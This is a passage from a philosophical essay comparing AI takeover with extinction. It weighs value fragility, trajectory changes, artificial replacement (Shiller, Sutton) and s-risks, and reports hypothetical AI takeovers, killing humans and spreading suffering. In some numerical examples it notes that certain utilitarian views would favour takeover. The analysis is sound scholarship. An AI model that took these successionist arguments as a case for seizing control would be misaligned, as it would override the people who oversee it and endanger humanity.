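He illustrates this with a story in which humans meet the drones of an alien ant queen. The drones politely explain that they would love to kill everyone and lay eggs in their bodies, but the humans are too powerful. When the humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones reply that this is a human trait. The humans may wish the queen well, but that doesn't give her a reason to care what happens to them.

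So the cosmopolitan can't be equally tolerant of every possible ruler. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society can't survive if it tolerates everything. A diverse civilisation might tolerate a few minds that care nothing for diversity or sentience. But if one of them controlled everything, it could kill its neighbours or stop any from arising.

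This is a good answer to the simple charge of speciesism, because the two authors would welcome non-human successors of the right kind, but it does not answer the charge that they are too pessimistic about the successors we are likely to get. In the comments on Soares's post, Paul Christiano said that Soares didn't seem to understand the position of people such as Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson. In Christiano's summary, paperclips and endlessly repeated patterns make us lose sympathy with AI successors only because these examples rest on the assumption that what the successors build will be sterile. He added that we have benefited from changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have preferred to prevent.

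Soares tells another story about a less sterile future, in which an AI fills galaxies with very complex puppet shows, no two alike, but the AI has no feelings and there is no audience. The story shows that complexity isn't enough for value, but not that an audience is unlikely. Soares writes that his aim in the post is to state his position rather than argue for it at length.

### Are happy minds enough?

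The fragility argument is much weaker for a total utilitarian who thinks that well-being consists only of pleasure. By that standard, nothing is wrong with a mind that replays one perfect experience, or with one that feels it has helped a friend when it hasn't. Only leaving out conscious experience, or the pleasure in it, would clearly make the future worthless.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a future in which an AI fills the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. They say this would likely be an "incomprehensible tragedy" compared with the richer future that could have been. The total utilitarian just described would consider it close to the best possible outcome.

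Suppose a utilitarian thinks a superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of filling the universe with happy minds and would otherwise create nothing of value. If humans would create as much happiness as a successful AI, *r* is 0.2 for this utilitarian, and cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is still worth 8 million years of delay. But humans might spend most of their resources on variety, art and friendship, and create only a tenth as much happiness. In that case *r* is 2, and the utilitarian should want the takeover. These figures are invented, but they show that *r* can be high on some moral views even if happy AI civilisations are unlikely.

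Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that there is more to a good future than pleasure. Most people would agree, but this wouldn't persuade a utilitarian who values only pleasure. They could also argue that pleasure is easy to specify wrongly. An AI that learned to maximise the outward signs of pleasure might build systems that report bliss and feel nothing. This second reply works even if pleasure is all that matters, though it again depends on what training produces.

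### Future humans

Later generations will also have values different from ours. If a small difference in values can remove nearly all of the future's value, human control may not be worth much either. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, call a related problem human non-alignment. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist (who values nature for its own sake) and a Christian might agree on policy today, but if AI gave them the power, each might choose a future that the others would consider catastrophic. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, sees a similar tendency in discussions of AI risk, where more and more agents, including humans, come to seem too misaligned to trust with optimising the whole universe.

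Human failures of this kind would raise *r*, as ordinary drift in human values does, so the more generally fragility applies, the less it distinguishes an AI-run future from a human one. If the best future is worth 100, an AI-run future 0.5 and the human future 80, *r* is about 0.006. If humans would also miss most of the value and reach only 1, *r* is 0.5.

Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't want to preserve today's opinions. He argues that a change for the better needs a standard of what is better, which people carry in their brains. Later humans who inherit that standard can reject many of our beliefs and still improve on them, whereas an AI without it would change in some other direction. In the supplement, he and Soares call a future locked forever into the values of 21st-century humans "outright dystopian".

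Grace and Young list a similar counterargument, that human values might turn out to be reasonably alike, perhaps after long reflection. Nobody knows whether they would, but the reply doesn't depend on complete agreement. The Christian and the deep ecologist would probably both keep conscious beings in the universe, and neither is likely to replay one experience forever. Nearly all humans get bored and feel pleasure and pain, so the omissions that Yudkowsky fears most are less likely under human control. They are still possible, because a human utilitarian with total power might build the galaxies of tiny pleasure-brains, a future that Yudkowsky and Soares consider a tragedy.

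### Limited goals and small amounts of kindness

The argument doesn't quite require an AI that pursues a single goal without limit, though critics often object that real systems won't do this. In Soares's puppet-show story, an engineer doubts that the AI will be monomaniacal. A colleague answers that humans would look monomaniacal to an AI that wanted only to make a certain kind of squiggle, because we would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations and never set one aside for squiggles. Similarly, an AI could have a thousand complicated goals and still devote no resources to anything we value.

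The argument requires that the AI control most of the resources and give our values little or no weight. If it took only a small share and left the other stars alone, others could still create value there.

An AI also wouldn't need to share our values perfectly. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises *U* + *W*, where we can read *U* as a correct measure of everything people value and *W* as an unrelated goal. If *W* can vary by at most one unit, the AI will never give up more than one unit of *U* to get more *W*. The result will be good as long as one unit is small compared with how much *U* the AI can achieve. So extra goals can be harmless when our values are all present and carry enough weight. The post concludes that values are reasonably robust once they are fully spelled out, and that the fragility lies in defining them.

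A commenter on that post objected that things can exist in large quantities without anyone maximising them. People produce a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, without trying to. Happy minds might likewise be a by-product of an AI's other projects, if conscious minds are the most efficient way to do certain kinds of work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that more efficient ways exist. Their argument therefore depends on a fact about consciousness that they say they can't establish with any confidence.

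Christiano, who puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, suggested that AI systems might care a little about what weaker creatures want, as humans do, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. An AI with a trace of such concern might leave humanity alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Soares doubted that humans are kind in quite this way. He said he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same money could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. Christiano took this to mean that human help could be as objectionable to the fish as murder would be to us. He replied that most people who wanted to help someone would ask them first, and would not murder them if they objected.

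If Christiano is right, people alive at the time of a takeover have much better prospects than Yudkowsky and Soares think, but the value of the long-term future would hardly change. A trillionth of the Virgo Supercluster's 10¹³ stars is ten stars, which would be plenty for everyone now alive. Yet if value is proportional to resources and the AI did nothing worthwhile with the rest, *r* would be only 10⁻¹².

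## The case that AI risk is not pure but still a top priority

Preventing an AI takeover can be worthwhile even if the future after it would still have considerable value. If *r* is 0.5, half of an astronomical amount of value is at stake, and people can influence very little else of that size. For this reason, several writers still rank AI among the world's most important problems, even though they accept Barnett's distinction between an AI takeover and an asteroid and agree that AI systems might build something valuable.

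### Changing the course of civilisation

This case builds on *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument* (2013) by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Bostrom had compared settling the universe sooner with settling it at all. Beckstead argued that the same reasoning supports any positive trajectory change, whether or not it prevents a catastrophe. A reform that made a settled universe 1 percent better at every moment for a billion years would be worth as much as a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk, or as starting settlement 10 million years earlier.

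William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford and at Forethought, applied this idea to AI in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He discusses AI takeover together with the lock-in of values, meaning that particular values become fixed for a very long time. He treats disasters that would end civilisation separately, because after a takeover the AI systems would carry civilisation on. In 2025 he distinguished human extinction from "total extinction", in which no intelligent life from Earth remains, and listed four things people could work on:

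- making sure that intelligent life from Earth has a future at all;
- making human-controlled futures better;
- making AI-controlled futures better;
- making human-controlled futures more likely.

Preventing a takeover mostly belongs under the last of these. Barnett is right that the first item's importance doesn't by itself make such work important, but the work could be just as important for other reasons.

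MacAskill suspects that we have more room to improve the future than to secure it. His model, introduced in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, multiplies the chance that we survive by the value of the future if we do. If the chance is 80 percent and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 percent of its potential, the expected value is 8 percent of what is possible. Eliminating all the remaining risk would raise that to 10 percent, and so would improving the surviving future from 10 to 12.5 percent of its potential. The model counts a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value as a failure to survive, even if humans live on. If the AI built a moderately good civilisation, the model would count that as survival with a less valuable future.

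### Is the future nearly all or nothing?

Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called *Maxipok*, under which altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against using this rule alone, and gives an example in which it leads to the wrong choice. In the example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 percent worse at all times. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who followed Maxipok would create the government anyway.

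Maxipok would be a good guide if what the article calls *Dichotomy* were true. According to Dichotomy, nearly all likely futures are worth either close to nothing or some very large amount, and nobody can move the future out of these two clusters. Altruists could then do little except make the good cluster more likely. After an AI takeover, each possible AI civilisation would be worth either almost nothing or almost as much as the best human one, and an *r* of 0.4 would only reflect uncertainty about which we would get.

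The article considers three defences of Dichotomy. Bostrom suggested the first, that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. The article's counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules the world and might learn what is morally valuable but not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart.

Defenders of convergence can argue that people in a very rich civilisation could devote most of its resources to moral causes even if their moral preferences were weak. People get less and less out of spending more on themselves, whereas a moral cause can absorb resources almost without limit. Suppose someone gets √*x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* on themselves and only a thousandth of a unit from each unit they spend on doing good. They will keep the first 250,000 units and give away the rest, which is more than 99.9 percent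 if they have a billion. But people might use these resources to build endless temples to a favoured god, which would do little good if their religion was mistaken. Some selfish desires can also absorb unlimited resources, such as a collector's desire to own as many star systems as possible.

The second defence is that value has an upper limit, and that any reasonably good civilisation would come close to it. Most of us would not trade a future of a hundred billion very happy people, living in freedom and peace on a restored Earth, for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. MacAskill finds this intuition hard to dismiss, but he also sees serious problems with views on which extra happy lives count for less and less. One problem is that badness does not seem to have a similar limit. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so on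 this view a tiny chance of filling the accessible universe with suffering could outweigh all the good that survival might bring. A low upper limit would also weaken the case against AI takeover, because a fairly good AI civilisation might reach it too, making *r* almost 1.

The third defence is that the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than nearly all the other uses future civilisations are likely to choose. A civilisation that didn't aim for the best use would then achieve almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. The article is agnostic about this claim, which, if true, would also lower the expected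 value of a future under human control. If only the best use counts, *r* depends mainly on whether humans or AI systems are more likely to find and choose it.

Even if the best use of the universe is vastly better than the rest, the future could achieve part of its potential, because different groups might divide the universe up. If one group used its 30 percent share in the best way and everyone else produced nothing of value, the future would achieve 30 percent of its potential. Increasing that group's share by one percentage point would add a full point of value, while cutting extinction risk by one point would add only 0.3. This seems to be the strongest objection to Dichotomy, because it doesn't depend on a theory of value and a share can be any size.

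The article also argues that if we aren't sure whether likely futures fall into two clusters, as Dichotomy claims, our overall estimate should include some probability of everything in between. Dichotomy might still dominate the calculation, because the stakes might be much higher if it is true. But anyone who gives it extra weight for that reason should give even more to theories with still higher stakes, and there is no obvious place to stop.

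*Beyond Existential Risk* therefore recommends working on "grand challenges", which it defines as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Its examples include the goals of the first human-level AI systems, the design of a global government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. It suggests that people could delay irreversible decisions on these matters or try to make better ones. It still considers reducing existential risk important.

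All of this assumes that such decisions have lasting effects. According to the article, if only extinction had lasting effects, we should try to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives, and AI alignment would not help with that. Barnett draws the same conclusion, but the article's position is that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

### How, more than when

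Ryan Greenblatt made the same disagreement explicit when Barnett asked which action could have vastly more value than acceleration. Greenblatt answered that keeping humans in control while AI transforms the world "very obviously has relatively massive effects", though he accepted that people could dispute whether those effects were good or bad.

By the formula for acceptable delay, as much is at stake if AI rule would be better than ours (an *r* of 1.5) as if it would be worse (an *r* of 0.5). In either case, who has control matters far more than a few years of delay. The stakes are small only if *r* is extremely close to 1, or if control would soon have changed hands anyway.

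Greenblatt thinks that someone who expects AI systems to have better values than humans should work on improving those values further rather than hurrying AI development. Barnett argues that few humans are utilitarians and that AI systems may be no worse, which suggests to Greenblatt that both would leave an enormous amount of value unrealised. Greenblatt says that if he shared these beliefs, he would be very excited about campaigning for humanity to hand most resources to a carefully designed AI successor, whose moral views people could accept as broadly reasonable without knowing their own position in society.

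Suppose that a human-run future is worth 10 units, a typical AI-run future 12, and a future run by a carefully designed successor 60. Moving from human control to a typical AI adds 2 units, and choosing the better successor adds another 48. Greenblatt estimates that a year of acceleration adds only about a ten-billionth of the future's value. A utilitarian who welcomes AI rule therefore has a strong reason to care about which AI systems take over.

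Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans in control would achieve more than influencing the AI systems that replace them, because humans who stayed in control could still create AI systems with good values later. He also allows that, on Barnett's assumptions, influence over AI values might depend more on who has power than on technical methods. An engineer who knew how to give an AI good values could do little if the company building it wanted something else.

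Pablo Stafforini, the Forum user who argued for focusing on AI sentience, thinks more generally that how a transformative technology unfolds matters more than when, for many technologies and under many assumptions. He thinks timing matters mainly because it affects how well things go. If a year's delay improved the expected value of the future by one part in a million, the benefit would be 10,000 times the loss Greenblatt estimated. But speeding up by a year would be just as valuable if it led to an equally large improvement, so we can't tell from Stafforini's principle whether to slow down.

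He admitted that he had suggested plausible ways to influence the long-term future but had not rigorously shown that we can. Barnett could accept everything Stafforini says about the importance of a good transition and still doubt that anyone knows how to bring one about.

### A debate about extinction

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate about whether extra effort should go towards preventing extinction or towards improving the futures in which we survive. According to *Announcing Existential Choices Debate Week* (Tremlett, 2025), users placed their picture on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the claim that preventing extinction was better, and could add a comment. They were to think about where the next talented person or funder without a preference of their own would do the most good.

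Tremlett defined extinction as the loss of all intelligent life from Earth, so it would not count as extinction if AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives. This definition grouped most work against AI takeover with attempts to improve the future, which surprised many participants. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting in *Discussion Thread*, thought AI risk deserved the most attention but voted against prioritising extinction. He regards AI risk as almost entirely a question of how good the future will be, and thinks literal extinction is mostly a risk from future wars. William Kiely ignored the definition because it was so far from ordinary usage, and voted for prioritising extinction.

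In the comments collected in *Discussion Thread* (2025), Tremlett considered counting a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagree about morality would then disagree about what extinction is. Of MacAskill's four kinds of work, he preferred instead to group preventing extinction with keeping humans in control, and improving human-run futures with improving AI-run ones. Two people who both put AI safety first could therefore have voted on opposite sides, so we could learn little from the vote count about how the Forum ranks AI risk.

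### AI, pandemics and asteroids

If AI takeover isn't a pure risk, we have to compare it with other catastrophes by how much value each would destroy. Extinction may not be fully pure either, because intelligent life could evolve again on Earth, or aliens could eventually use the stars we would have used. To include these possibilities in *r*, we have to set the zero point at a universe where nobody ever uses those resources, whereas Greaves sets it at human extinction.

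Greenblatt, who expects intelligence to re-evolve within about 300 million years, thinks people may somewhat overrate how bad total extinction would be. He estimates that a delay that long would lose only about 3 percent of the available resources. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is more doubtful. In a written discussion hosted by Tremlett, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), he said it was reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces a culture that keeps accumulating technology, as ours does. If so, an engineered pandemic that killed only humans might end intelligent life on Earth for good, even if most other species survived. He suggested this may be the most important way total extinction could happen. Much more would have to re-evolve after an asteroid that destroyed all complex life, so on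 Greenblatt's view the asteroid should have a lower *r* than the pandemic.

An expanding AI could prevent both kinds of recovery. Greenblatt described a possible case in which misaligned AI systems take over but keep most humans alive, and some good things happen elsewhere. In this case, the long-term outcome is still somewhat worse than if all life on Earth had died out beforehand, because aliens would then have had about a 50 percent chance of settling most of the same region, and their values were closer to ours than the AIs' values were.

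Suppose that the future without a catastrophe is worth 100, and that after extinction there is a 60 percent chance that a new species or aliens will use the resources and achieve half as much as we would have. Then *r* for extinction is 0.3. Suppose also that an AI takeover rules them out and leaves a civilisation worth 20, so its *r* is 0.2. Each percentage point of takeover risk then reduces expected value by 0.8 units, and each point of extinction risk reduces it by 0.7. Preventing a percentage point of takeover risk is therefore more valuable, even though the AI civilisation has some value.

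If the AI civilisation is instead worth 30 and the chance of someone else using the resources is only 40 percent, the two values of *r* swap and the ranking reverses. A point of extinction risk now reduces expected value by 0.8, and a point of takeover risk reduces it by 0.7. We know little about how often intelligence evolves or what aliens value, so a difference this small shouldn't determine anyone's priorities.

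How likely each catastrophe is probably matters more. Fin Moorhouse, who has written with MacAskill on preparing for advanced AI, puts the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1 percent, partly because he struggles to imagine an AI disaster that leaves no AI systems behind. MacAskill suggests 1 to 5 percent for passing a point of no return, after which technologically capable life never evolves again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, puts the risk of extinction at about 90 percent without such a ban, but he counts an AI takeover as extinction because he doubts that AI successors would count as life or matter morally.

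Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 percent and, purely for illustration, the chance of AI takeover is 10 percent. If *r* is 0.3 after extinction and 0.2 after a takeover, eliminating the extinction risk would gain 0.7 units and eliminating the takeover risk would gain 8. Eliminating the takeover risk would still gain more if *r* after a takeover were anything below 0.93. With MacAskill's upper figure of 5 percent for extinction, eliminating that risk would gain 3.5 units, and takeover would be the larger problem only if *r* after a takeover is below 0.65. A person can therefore believe that AI systems would create a fairly good civilisation and still consider takeover the larger problem, provided they think it is much more likely than extinction. Someone like Barnett, who thinks a violent takeover unlikely, can't rely on this calculation.

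### What rises within AI work

The only way to reduce the expected loss from a pure risk is to make the catastrophe less likely. With AI takeover, people can also try to improve what follows. If the chance of takeover is 10 percent and *r* is 0.2, the expected loss is 8 units. Raising *r* to 0.3 would reduce the loss by 1 unit, as much as cutting the probability of takeover by 1.25 percentage points. The character of AI systems (their values and dispositions) therefore matters even if developers fail to keep control of them. An AI that valued the flourishing of other minds would leave a better future than one that was indifferent to them, even if both disobeyed their makers. MacAskill thinks hardly anyone is interested in making a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future if it is going to kill us all anyway.

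The welfare of AI systems matters more for a similar reason. If most future minds are digital, how their lives go could determine most of the future's value, whoever is in charge. Siebe Rozendal, another participant in the debate, considered work on digital sentience the clearest example of work that would greatly affect the value of the future while barely changing the risk of extinction. Charlie Harrison warned that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds as they now treat farm animals. This could happen even with perfect alignment, if AI systems are obedient and humans are firmly in control. Zach Stein-Perlman, however, was sceptical that norms of being nice to today's language models would do much to bring about the best futures, and said he hadn't seen anyone write out the argument.

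He thought that preventing people from using AI to seize power might help more. A small group with obedient AI systems could take over a country or the world without any failure of alignment or any risk to human survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes spreading power so that no single company or country dominates the institutions that govern advanced AI, and having responsible and humble people design any institutions that might become permanent. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, described this kind of work in deliberately cynical terms, saying that trajectory changes are themselves long-term power grabs by people with a certain set of values. This description is least fair to efforts that keep decisions open or spread power widely, since they don't require anyone to choose the final values in advance.

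Technical alignment would then be only one of several priorities. A Forum user argued that many fears about losing control of the future could come true even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted, because countries might fail to coordinate. The user compared this to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed more because of politics than engineering. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill said he was now looking for neglected problems of this kind that might be about as important as AI takeover or engineered viruses.

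### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

Many participants in the debate doubted that we know how to make the future better. The user Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction, but much harder. Tremlett was unconvinced that people can shape the values of superintelligent AI. He also felt uneasy about trying, because visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad to him now.

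MacAskill replied that this work is also far more neglected. The United States government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. He doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he thinks there is demand for reducing the risk and that it will grow as the danger becomes clearer. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for comparing ordinary public investments is much of a guide to the value of avoiding extinction. MacAskill's historical argument is more persuasive. About a decade earlier, he had been sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work on it. Years of research and new organisations proved him wrong, so early pessimism about other ways of improving the future may be mistaken too.

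The choice between reducing extinction risk and improving the future may also be less sharp in practice. jackva, another Forum user, objected to the whole debate, arguing that few projects predictably serve only one of these aims. Dan Keys gave the example of a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it could kill you and because you might survive with a much worse life. Preventing an AI takeover could likewise be the best way both to reduce extinction risk and to improve the future.

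Mogensen was more worried about whether the improvements would last. Extinction is permanent, or nearly so, whereas later generations can undo a change in values or institutions. He asked MacAskill whether the case for improving the future depends on a lock-in event happening soon. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, because advanced AI could enforce institutions indefinitely or because whoever first settled a star system could defend it. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

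## Views that judge replacement or suffering directly

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. Extinction still seems much worse than all those deaths. According to Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the key difference seems to be that ordinary deaths leave survivors. Philosophers disagree about why that matters. Some, like Bostrom, point to the vast number of happy lives the future could contain. Others think we should conserve humanity because it is already valuable, much as we might conserve an ancient forest.

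People who want to conserve humanity, or who care far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, can't work out how bad an AI takeover would be by adding up the well-being that follows it. Some philosophers and AI researchers would welcome replacement by AI, though usually on conditions that a takeover is unlikely to meet.

### Survival for its own sake

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to try to sustain it into the future. Someone can want humanity to last without wanting it to fill the Virgo Supercluster, just as someone can want to save tigers from extinction without wanting as many tigers as possible. On this view, settling the stars a century late would lose almost nothing of value, provided that humanity survives the wait.

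Frick's view appeals to people who think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality, and Frick discusses a problem John Broome found with it. Suppose a catastrophe harms everyone alive and also prevents billions of births. The harm is bad and the missing births are neutral, so the catastrophe should be bad overall. But on some versions of the intuition, the missing births cancel out the harm, and the catastrophe doesn't make the world worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". Final value gives us a separate reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't by itself solve Broome's problem.

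In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argues from what people already care about. Cancer researchers and teachers, for example, contribute to work that will continue long after they die. If they learned that humanity would end soon after their deaths, much of this work might seem pointless to them, even though they would live just as long. Scheffler concludes that humanity's survival and flourishing matter to us in their own right, and also because without them we could not lead lives full of things we value.

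A total utilitarian mainly fears what MacAskill calls total extinction, which leaves no intelligent life from Earth, whereas the extinction of our species is enough to destroy what Frick wants to preserve. As far as human survival is concerned, an asteroid that kills everyone and an AI that kills everyone are equally bad, and *r* is 0 after any takeover that kills all humans, however happy the AI systems are. If an AI instead kept some humans alive as people keep pandas, the species would survive, but hardly in the way Scheffler hopes.

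It is less clear what has to survive for humanity to survive. *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on the meaning of the word, notes that Frick raises this question but gives no positive answer. The paper suggests that most people use the word to mean something closer to a corporate entity than simply all living humans. A company can outlast all its original staff, so perhaps humanity could outlast all its humans if AI systems took over its work.

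John Danaher suggests in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that robots with a mix of human and non-human qualities could give us a "collective afterlife", Scheffler's term for the lives that continue after our own and help make ours meaningful. But an AI that killed everyone for their resources would probably have little interest in curing cancer or teaching children, so it's hard to see how it could give meaning to the lives of people who care about these things.

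### A good century or two bad years

Barnett offers a useful test of these views, a choice between a century of utopia before extinction and two years of misery before new humans replace the existing population. A person who gave human survival absolute priority would have to choose the misery. Very few people would, so the example is a good argument against absolute priority.

It is a much weaker argument against giving survival some value of its own. For 8 billion people, the century is 800 billion good years. Someone could value survival at 700 billion good years and still choose the century. That person would also give up 7 billion good years, or more than ten months for everyone alive, to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

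The replacements in the example are also a completely new set of humans. If they inherited none of our languages, institutions or unfinished work, the species would continue, but much of what Scheffler values would not. Scheffler's argument also suggests that people might struggle to enjoy the century in utopia if they knew that humanity would end after it.

A better test would give everyone now alive the same good century and change only what comes afterwards. Suppose they could leave the world either to their descendants or to equally happy aliens. Someone who prefers the descendants gives human survival some weight beyond the interests of the living and total happiness. Barnett compares such people to nationalists who put the nation above the people who live in it. The comparison is fair if those who prefer the descendants would sacrifice the living without limit, but most of us accept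 giving up something to preserve things we value, including languages and old buildings.

### Choosing better successors

Derek Shiller (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017) thinks concern for future generations could be a reason to end the human species. He argues that if people learn to design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, the "good and decent" thing would be to let them replace us.

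Shiller starts from the common belief that we shouldn't greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. This belief is harder to explain than it looks, because if we go on polluting, different people will meet and have different children. The people who suffer from a hotter climate will then owe their existence to the pollution, so it won't have made them worse off. If polluting is still wrong, the reason must be that we could have had a future with better lives in it, whoever lived them. Shiller argues that the same reason applies when we could make the future much better with little sacrifice. He adds that most major policies do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we might have to reject nearly all of them.

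Shiller then assumes that artificial minds can have every morally relevant feature of human minds, including consciousness, and that their makers can fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and physical decline. If so, the land and energy that support human beings could support creatures with better lives.

One objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that designing new creatures will probably be easier than repairing bodies that didn't evolve to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Another objection is that humans make the world more diverse. He answers that artificial creatures could differ from one another much more than humans do, and that a few small human communities could remain to add diversity. This concession would give Frick at least part of what he wants.

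Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and his proposal doesn't require anyone to kill themselves. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. An AI takeover would override people's wishes and might kill them. It would also violate Shiller's assumption that we can choose our successors' traits, since a misaligned AI is one whose makers failed to give it the goals they intended. So his argument favours replacement only once alignment has largely succeeded.

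A numerical example shows how much the choice of successor matters. Suppose the human future is worth 100, a future run by good successors is worth 150 and one run by bad successors is worth 10. If a quarter of the AI systems that might seize power are good, a takeover is worth 45 on average. That is less than 100, so even someone who prefers good successors to humans should try to prevent a takeover. They should agree to a voluntary handover only if they are more than 64 percent sure that the successor is good. If a test passed every good system and 10 percent of the bad ones, 77 percent of the systems that passed would be good, which is enough to justify a handover. If it passed 40 percent of the bad ones, only 45 percent of the systems that passed would be good, and humans should stay in control.

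An asteroid would still be worse than the takeover in this example because it would leave neither humans nor successors. A supporter of replacement therefore has reasons to prevent both the asteroid and the takeover, and to find out which AI systems would be worth handing over to.

Shiller admits that readers may take his conclusion as evidence that one of his premises is wrong. He finds it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds are conscious. That doubt is a strong reason against an early handover, which might replace billions of conscious beings with machines that feel nothing.

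### Is succession inevitable?

Richard Sutton thinks that AI systems, or humans augmented by AI, will take over whether or not humanity decides that they should. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons:

- humanity has no agreed view of how to run the world;
- researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works;
- they won't stop at human-level intelligence;
- the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

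Sutton accepts that the succession of humans by AI could turn out badly, but he encourages people to think positively about it. Humans can have intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understand it could change it deliberately. He considers this shift from replication to design one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. He also thinks we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them.

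Patel agreed with all four reasons but didn't find them very reassuring. He pointed out that the Nazis were humans too, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even if they were our descendants. Sutton said he was open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind. He suggested that we treat AI systems somewhat like children, in that we shouldn't plan their careers in detail but can teach them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

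Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but he agreed that general principles could help. He also said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his first reason for thinking succession inevitable. If nobody can decide on humanity's behalf, it's unclear who could consent to a handover. More intelligent systems might also gain power without anyone's consent. Sutton's argument may show that a takeover is hard to prevent, but that wouldn't make the takeover the kind of replacement Shiller defends.

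Opponents of replacement have also become more vocal. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", where former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI could be just a tool for human flourishing. The article calls for a new humanism to stop "AI successionists" from winning. Carson's proposal would avoid the question of succession as long as AI remained a tool. Sutton would doubt that AI can remain one, and Shiller would ask whether keeping it as a tool means giving up the chance to create much better lives.

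*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a LessWrong essay mostly about how ideas in favor of replacement spread, tries to explain their appeal. Thinking about AI progress and its dangers is painful, and people can relieve this discomfort by deciding that replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may well explain why some people hold the belief, but they could still be right.

A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposed three slogans that come closer to arguments: replacement won't be voluntary, the AI you want isn't the one you'll get, and you can't take replacement back. The first two are objections to a takeover or a careless handover. The third also applies to a careful handover, because the wrong successor could pass even a good test.

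### When suffering comes first

Suffering-focused altruists, including researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, think preventing intense suffering is much more important than creating happiness. Suppose one life of terrible suffering counts as much as 100 very happy lives. A future in which 99 percent of people are very happy and 1 percent suffer terribly would then be slightly worse than nothing, because every hundred people would add 99 units of good and 100 of bad. Someone who gave happiness and suffering equal weight would count 99 units of good and 1 of bad, and consider the same future wonderful.

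Even a civilisation where almost everybody flourishes could contain a huge number of people who suffer. Bostrom's cautious estimate is that 10²³ people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster. If 1 percent of them suffered, that would be 10²¹ people, over a hundred billion times as many as are alive today. A risk of suffering on this scale is called an *s-risk*.

Because AI takeover is a non-pure risk, suffering-focused altruists have a reason to prioritise it over asteroids. An asteroid would cause terrible suffering when it struck, but it would leave behind an empty world with no suffering. A civilisation run by AI could spread suffering across galaxies for billions of years.

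The AI systems in charge could cause suffering without being cruel, because an AI indifferent to suffering would accept any amount of it for a slight gain in efficiency. They might run vast numbers of smaller programs to supervise machines or do research, and some of these programs might be able to suffer. They might also simulate the history of evolution in such detail that the simulated animals felt pain. Rival AI systems could threaten to torture minds that their opponents cared about.

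Competition could make this indifference more common. A civilisation that wants to avoid suffering must give up some of the fastest ways to expand, so the civilisations that spread furthest may tend to care less about it. This could happen to human civilisations too. All of this is speculative, and nobody knows whether such programs would feel anything. But there could be so many of them that even a small probability of suffering would matter.

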